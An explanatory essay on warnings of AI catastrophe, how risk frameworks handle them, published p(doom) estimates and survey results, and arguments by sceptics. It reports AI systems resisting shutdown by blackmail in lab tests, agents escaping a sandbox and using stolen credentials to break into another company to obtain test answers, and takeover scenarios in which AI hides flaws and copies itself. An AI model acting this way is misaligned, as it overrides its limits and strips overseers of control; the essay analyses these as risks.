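# Warnings of AI catastrophe from the people who build AI, and how governments respond

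## What is feared, and what a risk framework does with a fear

Some of the people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies warn that their technology could kill very large numbers of people or end human control of the world. Others in the industry call this nonsense. Governments have responded partly with risk frameworks, official documents that name risks and set out how organisations should assess and manage them. These frameworks differ considerably in which of these outcomes they include. One reason is that their method is much better suited to floods and factory fires than to events that have never happened.

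Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content by learning the patterns of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers pass huge amounts of data through layers of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. Many of these models now also work as agents, which write and run code and operate other software with limited human oversight.

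The worry about such machines is older than the companies. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility that people would lose control of them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had the danger in mind when they set up their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company has worked on steering AI models reliably since it was founded.

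### The routes to disaster

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes two broad fears among experts, that people will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon and that they will lose control of it. Amodei treats the use of AI to seize power as a separate danger. Safety engineers break such scenarios into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for several of the feared outcomes but assigns them no probabilities.

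Misuse means using an AI model to do harm, for example to make a weapon. Amodei worries most about biological attack. In Chin's version, a developer releases a capable model, a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen, and many people die. Amodei argues that people able to release a plague have usually been trained biologists with careers and a lot to lose, while most people who would like to kill strangers at random lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in 1995, but it lacked the ability to attack with a contagious agent. Amodei thinks a model that could guide an average person through weeks of laboratory work, fixing mistakes along the way, would give the biologist's skill to people who so far have only the motive.

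How far models already do this is disputed. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Early trials found little or no difference between novices who had a model and novices who had only the internet. A later trial, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. Amodei estimates that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas. All of this evidence comes from harmless stand-in tasks, because a realistic experiment might break national security law or a weapons treaty. Someone with excellent instructions also still needs equipment and materials. Materials may be easier to get than equipment. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. The objection he takes most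 seriously is that disturbed people may not have the patience for months of work, or may not find disease an appealing weapon. He calls this flimsy protection, since it fails if even one person has the motive.

A cyber attack has the same structure: a model good at finding software flaws, an intrusion, then damage to critical infrastructure. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in real operations, although Bengio and colleagues found, on evidence up to December 2025, that it had mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster or larger. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch the flaws first. Amodei ranks the danger below that from biology partly for that reason, and partly because cyber attacks are much less likely to kill as many people.

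Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is closely related to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions.

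Misaligned AI can be harmless, as with a game character that goes to the wrong corner. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for a serious loss of control. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. In the scenario that most alarms developers, AI also speeds up its own development. Amodei reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next model, which will speed up work on the one after it. In this scenario, a generation of models eventually builds its successor without people. Capability then climbs quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, and a system with an undetected alignment flaw is now able to conceal it. The system copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown, and by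 the time anyone sees the problem, they cannot correct it.

The last part of this chain is the least worked out. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover rarely include the physical steps, and had to borrow a fictional scenario to draw the diagram. The arguments rest on two general theses: that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. Amodei thinks that people who derive certain doom from this mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. His own, looser argument is that training produces all sorts of odd behaviour, some of it will persist, some of that will be destructive, and in a powerful enough system this could be fatal. He points to laboratory tests in which Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the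 shutdown. Critics call such tests entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody intended. His reply is reasonable, but it supports a possibility and doesn't indicate how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. They also noted that the length of task an agent can finish alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement needs to be updated often.

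The catastrophe could also happen slowly. Employers might replace people with AI one job at a time, each for sensible reasons, until most people have no income and little influence. This wouldn't require any AI to rebel, and people would lose control gradually.

People could also use an obedient AI to seize power. Amodei argues that repression has always depended on people to carry out orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. If one government or company gained sole control of AI far more capable than anyone else's, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Automated surveillance could read every conversation and identify dissenters before they could organise, and propaganda tailored to each person could keep the rest loyal. It might then be impossible to remove those in power. Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, but he also lists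 democracies and, with some embarrassment, AI companies. The assessment by Bengio and colleagues has sections on biological attack, cyber attack and loss of control, but none on seizure of power.

### Catastrophic and existential

"Doom" covers outcomes of quite different kinds. Some people mean literal extinction, Axios notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Frameworks need finer terms. A catastrophic risk is the risk of very large but survivable harm, and each framework sets its own threshold in deaths or money. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. (Usage is not uniform: Chin counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones.)

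A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because about 99 in every 100 people would survive. Bostrom (2013) illustrates this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* with a graph of world population on which the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show. He counts a catastrophe as existential only if it crushes the prospects of nearly all future generations as well as the present one.

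Suppose AI systems, or a dictator equipped with them, take over every important decision without killing anyone, and people can never regain control. This seems to fit Bostrom's category of existential risk called "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable form. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry likewise gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. Whether a takeover counts depends largely on whether it is permanent, which nobody could verify at the time, and on what prospects people are assumed to have had before it. A comfortable and well-run captivity is hard to classify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is, and asks among other things whether to define it by lost value or by lost potential. Bostrom also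 takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a transformation into something no longer biologically human need not count as a loss.

The distinction strongly affects which risks take priority. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that only the second war would also prevent all future generations from existing.

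### Likelihood times severity

Most risk frameworks follow a similar procedure. Someone names a hazard, describes how it could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe that harm is, ranks the risk against others, and assigns actions to whoever has to deal with it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats describing the scenario and estimating the risk as parts of the same task. An estimate is hard to check without a causal explanation of the harm, and it is hard to rank risks that have no estimates.

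Britain's National Risk Register is a typical case. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) page describes it as the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), experts inside and outside government propose risks, and a department takes responsibility for each one and assesses its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst form the risk could plausibly take. The scenario then goes onto a five-by-five grid, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page lists the grid's bands.

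| Score | Chance of the scenario occurring at least once in the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor |

The simplest way to rank risks is to multiply the probability of each event by the number of people it would kill. A flood with a 5% chance of killing 200 people has an expected toll of ten. A dam failure with a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000 has an expected toll of five, so the flood ranks first. This works because engineers can draw on river records and the history of dams.

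AI catastrophe has no such history. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, considers extrapolating from past deaths, as analysts can with terrorism. But deaths from AI are too few to show a trend, and any trend would describe today's technology, while the fear concerns systems that do not exist yet. Even the risk of a natural disaster large enough to end humanity is easier to estimate, because astronomers can count asteroids.

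Severity causes a different problem. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ human lives lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives. With a severity that large, almost any non-zero probability outranks every flood and dam failure on the list, and the ranking depends entirely on a figure nobody can measure. A grid like the British one avoids this by capping impact, but it then gives Parfit's 99% and 100% wars the same impact score, five. It also gives a one-in-600 chance and a one-in-a-billion chance the same likelihood score, one.

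Where data are lacking, frameworks usually rely on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030, and MIT FutureTech charts the averages. This is an orderly way to collect opinion, but an average can hide the disagreement that matters. If one expert gives catastrophe no points and another gives it 20, the chart shows ten, which is neither expert's view.

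Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that such figures make speculation look like measurement. They point out that governments have to prioritise and do not spend much effort on alien invasion. Bostrom answers that a risk does not become negligible because nobody can quantify it. Reassuring estimates are unreliable too. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true risk is 1%. That possible error alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The argument is sound, but it would apply equally to any frightening story with a weak rebuttal, so a government cannot use it to choose which stories to take up. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma",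 in which officials may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

### Four things to do with the claim

A framework can adopt the claim by listing the outcome as a separate risk and requiring someone to assess it, even though the assessment will rest largely on judgement.

They can also narrow the fear to a part that someone can measure. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice with a stand-in for weapons work, but not whether it will end civilisation. Chin notes that the capability tests at frontier companies generally concern weapons, cyber attack and autonomous behaviour. Narrowing gives inspectors something to inspect, but it tends to leave out whatever has no test, such as a slow loss of human influence. A framework can also treat AI as something that makes a familiar danger worse. Defence Online (2026), reporting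 on the July 2026 update to the British register, describes AI as accelerating cyber attacks, while an entry on the wider effects of AI is in a separate document, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

A third option is to leave the risk out for now because the evidence is too thin, preferably while saying what evidence would bring it in. Amodei wants something close to this for legislation, with transparency rules now and stronger rules if stronger evidence of danger appears. Or the writers can decide that the claim doesn't belong in the framework at all, as they would with an alien invasion.

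When a risk is missing from a finished document, it can be hard to tell whether the writers rejected it or postponed considering it. The two differ in the reason the writers gave for leaving the risk out, and in whether anyone has a duty to look at it again.

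## The 2023 extinction statement and the spread of estimates behind it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of several leading AI companies.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, started the project that became the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. He later told Canadian MPs that researchers had long treated extinction as a taboo topic and feared for their careers if they talked about it. The statement's preamble gives a similar reason for publishing it, which is that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list of names would show them how many others share that concern. *A.I. Poses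 ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed it.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Two months earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a longer letter asking laboratories to stop training the largest models for six months. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed that letter, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite people who shared a general concern but might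 disagree about the specific risks or the steps to take. He thought a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message, and that readers of a longer text might object to small details, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

Altman signed this time, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman (then head of Inflection AI) and Emad Mostaque (then head of Stability AI). Musk did not sign, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), neither did anyone from Meta's leadership.

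The sentence makes a claim only about priority. It gives no probability, does not describe how AI would kill everyone, and proposes no remedy. People can therefore sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%, and whether they worry about engineered viruses or rogue machines. It also covers less than the usual idea of existential risk, which includes a permanent AI takeover that leaves everyone alive. Governments already plan for pandemics and nuclear war, the two risks it names for comparison, so if the signatories are right, those plans should also cover extinction from AI.

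Meyer thought the company heads had signed because the statement lacked detail, so it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. That criticism is fair as far as the text goes, but Altman did have remedies in mind. In the same month he backed government licences for the makers of the largest models, and with two colleagues he proposed an international body similar to the one that oversees nuclear energy. Licensing could also have suited a company that was already ahead. Meyer also repeated a complaint about the earlier letter, that it drew attention away from harms people could already see, such as propaganda and bias. Hendrycks said in the press release that governments and companies needed to deal with present harms as well.

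### What the estimates measure

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among online rationalists and AI researchers, and spread widely in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from under 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

The table gives statements by several signatories and their peers, with the outcome each person had in mind. Most of the quotations come from a dated collection by the campaign group ControlAI, which looks for alarming remarks, so the table probably under-represents reassuring ones. The August 2026 entries come from *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026).

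| Person | Role | Figure | Outcome | Time horizon or condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI | June 2011 |
| Paul Christiano | former OpenAI alignment researcher | 46% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | within ten years of building powerful AI | April 2023 |
| Dan Hendrycks | director, Center for AI Safety | more likely than not | extinction | if countries coordinate little or not at all | July 2023 |
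| Demis Hassabis | head of Google DeepMind | above zero | unspecified | none given | February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel and Turing laureate | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | none given | June 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | as above | 10–20% | human extinction | within three decades | reported August 2026 |
| Elon Musk | head of xAI, Tesla and SpaceX | 20% | "annihilation" | none given | February 2025 |
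| Elon Musk | as above | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | March 2025 |
| Sam Altman | head of OpenAI | none given | superintelligence is the greatest threat to humanity's existence | none given | October 2025 |
| Lila Ibrahim | chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | "not zero" | AI wipes out the human race | none given | August 2026 |

The figures in the table's third column refer to different events, so ranking them would be misleading. Christiano's 46% covers any way people might ruin their future soon after building powerful AI. He gave about 20% for an AI takeover specifically. Legg's range assumes that human-level AI already exists, so an unconditional figure would require multiplying it by the chance of that happening. Amodei's much-quoted 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which The Washington Times (2026) takes to include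 severe job disruption.

Musk's answers are hard to reconcile even with each other, and any of them could be reported as his "p(doom)". In February 2025 he gave a 20% chance of annihilation with no time limit, and a month later he gave up to 20% within ten years. Taken literally, the two would put nearly all the danger in the first decade. A year later he said it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. His figure for loss of control, if anyone builds such a machine, would therefore presumably be close to 100%, while his figure for annihilation is 20% or less.

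Hinton has two figures for a different reason. He puts the risk above 50% on his own reading of the problem, but he usually gives 10–20% because other people he respects think it is smaller. This is sensible for an individual, but a reader who takes the lower figure as independent confirmation of those people's estimates counts their opinions twice.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because he expected humanity to unite against the danger if it became serious. Some estimates take this kind of response into account and others do not, and few people say which they mean. If a high estimate frightened governments into reducing the risk, it could turn out to be wrong.

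### The 2023 survey of researchers

Famous people's remarks are a poor sample of opinion, since journalists and campaigners choose which ones to repeat. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to find out what ordinary AI researchers thought. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023 and shouldn't be read as current opinion.

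The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, puts the response rate at 15% in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

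Each respondent also received one of three randomly chosen questions about extinction. The basic version was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. Another was about the probability of people's inability to control AI causing the same result, and a third added a 100-year limit.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
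|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The figure that newspapers quote most, a mean of 14.4%, comes from the version of the question with the 100-year limit. The median was 5%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, like many other sources, reports the 14.4% as extinction risk, although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

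The median estimate for the chance of extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI by any means. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be likelier than all of them together. The discrepancy arose partly because people answer in round numbers, so a small rise in the share giving at least 10%, from 47% to 51%, was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a four-point difference.

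Other effects of wording are too large to dismiss in that way. The mean answer was 16.2% on the basic extinction question but only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes on the question everyone received. The second question should, if anything, have produced higher answers, because it assumed that the machines existed. The answers about timing are even less consistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, they gave 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but people with a settled forecast would not have moved it by 69 years because the question said "occupation" instead of "task".

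Some researchers also object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and argued that this framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many sceptics did the same, the results would be skewed. AI Impacts replies that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. It also found that the median was 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the same as for the whole group.

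People who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as those who had thought about it. This is a good answer to the charge that worried activists inflated the result, but it also makes the result less impressive as expert opinion. Five percent may be what a careful person writes down for something that sounds unlikely but that they can't rule out. The survey is better evidence for a weaker claim, that many AI researchers did not regard catastrophe as absurd. Even that claim needs qualifying, because 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

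A directly comparable update is hard to find. The team ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a newer survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential threat when asked an open question about what worries them most about AI. A larger group mentioned control or alignment of future systems. These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about how people use AI today.

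People who choose to attend events on the subject give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a Harvard audience asked a version of the basic extinction question before the speakers began. The higher figure could reflect both how much AI had improved since 2023 and who chose to attend, and the results cannot separate the two causes.

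### Whether a guess is better than nothing

Some people who give these numbers have little faith in them. Axios quotes Hinton's own estimate of 10–20% alongside his remark to CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Ibrahim, who signed the 2023 statement, said that anything beyond "not zero" would be guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that a percentage makes speculation look like measurement.

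A few estimates come with some of the reasoning behind them. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing laureate who signed, gave an estimate of about 20% in 2023. He based it partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn on humanity at scale. Readers can dispute these two probabilities separately, though each is also a guess. Multiplying them gives more than 25%, so his other considerations must have lowered the total.

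Another possible check is to ask superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on ordinary questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%, about twelve times the superforecasters' figure. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, so the exercise can't show which estimate is nearer the truth.

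Grace's reply to the whole objection is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never states a number. She prefers the stated guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guess of whichever official decides. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and thinks they should lead to urgent analysis more than to action based on the exact figures.

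How much this reply justifies depends on the decision. Suppose a government is considering whether to fund more alignment research. With eight billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of extinction means an expected 32 million deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million. If the research has a reasonable prospect of reducing the danger, it is worth funding at either figure, so the government does not need to know which is right. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up whatever medicines and economic growth the technology might have brought. A government might accept that loss at a 20% chance of extinction and refuse it at 0.4%, and the estimates don't settle which figure is right. So the reply justifies further investigation and fairly modest precautions, but it does little to settle whether to take measures as drastic as a ban.

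Researchers and the public also interpret the numbers differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that among researchers 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside the field hear it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster. They have a point, because an engineer who could not say whether a plane's chance of crashing was 1% or 20% would not let passengers board while the experts argued about method.

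### What the industry signed next

Altman's view of the danger has been fairly constant. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In June 2025 he described OpenAI as, above all, "a superintelligence research company". In October 2025 an interviewer asked whether he still held his 2015 view about superintelligence, and he answered "Yes".

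In the same month as that answer, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes its call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed at the launch. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement, which said that the risk of extinction mattered, but they did not sign this one, which called for a stop to the work their companies were doing.

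By July 2026, some of them were willing to sign something in between. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a request for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The main concern is AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and this time Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause.

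They had a recent reason to want it, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so the laboratories want an outside body to hold everyone to the same rules and check that they comply. This is a coherent reason to want a slowdown without starting one, but it is also convenient for a company that would like to keep going.

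The language became more urgent in September 2026. Pachocki wrote in a blog post that nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly, and Altman wrote that navigating the risks ahead "could go very wrong". Shortly afterwards, Altman said that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He said development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing it did not mean stopping. He did not say how much slower, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had complied.

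That month Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. In his statement on joining, he gave no percentage. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He thus distinguishes loss of control, which he expects under that condition, from mass death, which might follow, whereas a single p(doom) combines the two. Because his forecast depends on how robust alignment is, his fellow board members can ask how robust the company's methods are, and how anyone would know, before it trains a more powerful model.

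## LeCun, Andreessen and Sutton: advocates who reject the warning or accept the outcome

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He is the only one of the three who is not alarmed. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and Axios quotes him as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, goes further and thinks people fear AI because they misunderstand what it is. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for 2024, expects AI to eventually take over from people and thinks this may be good.

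### LeCun: clever machines need not want power

In a social media post summarised by The Decoder, LeCun argued that people who fear AI wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. The cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and people form hierarchies because they have an urge to dominate, which is much stronger in some than in others. A machine could therefore surpass people in most fields and stay under their control. According to CoinGeek, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that he expects this to happen.

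The usual reply is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. LeCun told Forlini that those agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but on his account the agents entered another company's systems to do well in a test, without any urge to dominate. That supports the worry his premise was meant to remove, although breaking into one company is far from taking over the world.

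LeCun also thinks the technology now causing alarm cannot become superintelligent. *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026) quotes him as saying that language models will "not lead to intelligence on a human level". In Seoul in October 2026, he said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

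That exception covers much of AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and software, so a model that excelled at nothing else might still help to build a more general successor. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to describe as reproducing stored knowledge. LeCun could still be right that language models will reach a limit. But his company, AMI Labs, has raised €890 million to develop "world models", which learn to predict events in the physical world, and he expects machines of some kind to surpass people. If AMI Labs succeeds, any limit on language models will only have postponed the problem.

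LeCun thinks engineers will find safe designs for AI, as they did for aircraft. In Seoul he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over. But he is not confident in the products now on sale. In January 2026 he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026).

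LeCun's comparison with aircraft depends on the claim that AI will improve gradually. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators made manufacturers fix the cause. This works only if early failures are small enough to survive, as the Hugging Face break-in was. If AI does improve gradually, there should be more such failures to learn from before any fatal one. But gradual progress can still be fast. The length of the software tasks that agents can finish has been doubling in well under a year, while aviation had decades to learn from its failures. Somebody also has to set and enforce the standards that the comparison assumes.

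Bengio is closer to LeCun on safe design than their public disagreement suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he still worried about AI that deceives people or tries to preserve itself, but that his research pointed to a technical solution and his optimism had risen "by a big margin". By November he was warning of danger again, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These positions are compatible, since a safe design may exist and companies may still build an unsafe one first.

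### Andreessen: a tool without goals

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology start-ups. A week after the 2023 extinction statement, he argued the opposite in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Animals fight to survive because they evolved to do so over billions of years, he argues, but AI did not evolve and is not alive, so it has no goals and can no more decide to kill people than a toaster can. He calls believing otherwise a "category error".

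In 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said that AI works no differently from a microwave because all it does is process data. But he also proposed a precaution that no one takes with microwaves, saying that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop.

Something can have a goal without being alive. In reinforcement learning, the method Sutton helped to found, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that predicting text is not a real goal because a prediction does not change the world. He would therefore partly agree with Andreessen about a language model that only predicts text. But he accepted that a system built to find mathematical proofs can have the goal of finding one. The loss-of-control scenario requires goals only in this limited sense. Andreessen's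 argument works best against the film version, in which a machine comes alive and starts to hate people.

The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, points out that its description of AI changes with the subject. Andreessen says every child will have a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but he describes AI as only code when he discusses its dangers. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

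Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks for a testable hypothesis and a way to know when the danger is getting close. In 2023 few people could answer him well. Researchers have since built tests for deception, resistance to shutdown and help with weapons, so parts of the warning can now be checked against evidence. No test could rule out that some future system will kill everyone, so none could confirm Andreessen's claim that no system ever will.

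Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, like earlier ones over electric lighting, cars and radio, and traces it to the myth of Prometheus and *Frankenstein*. He admits that some technologies did cause harm, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. Past panics are therefore a reason to be suspicious of alarm in general, but they do not show whether the fear of AI is justified. His history is also selective. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and why such people are missing from the archive of panics that Andreessen recommends.

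Andreessen accepts one of the feared harms, that AI will make crime and other misuse easier. Fortune (2023) reports that his answer is to use AI for defence as well. He also wants companies and governments to work together so that American and Western AI achieves "absolute global dominance" over China's.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's most influential argument is about who gains from the warnings. It draws on an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle in 1983, as the Independent Institute recounts. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought it evil, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported the bans because they earned more when legal sellers had to close. Yandle thought many regulations have both kinds of supporter.

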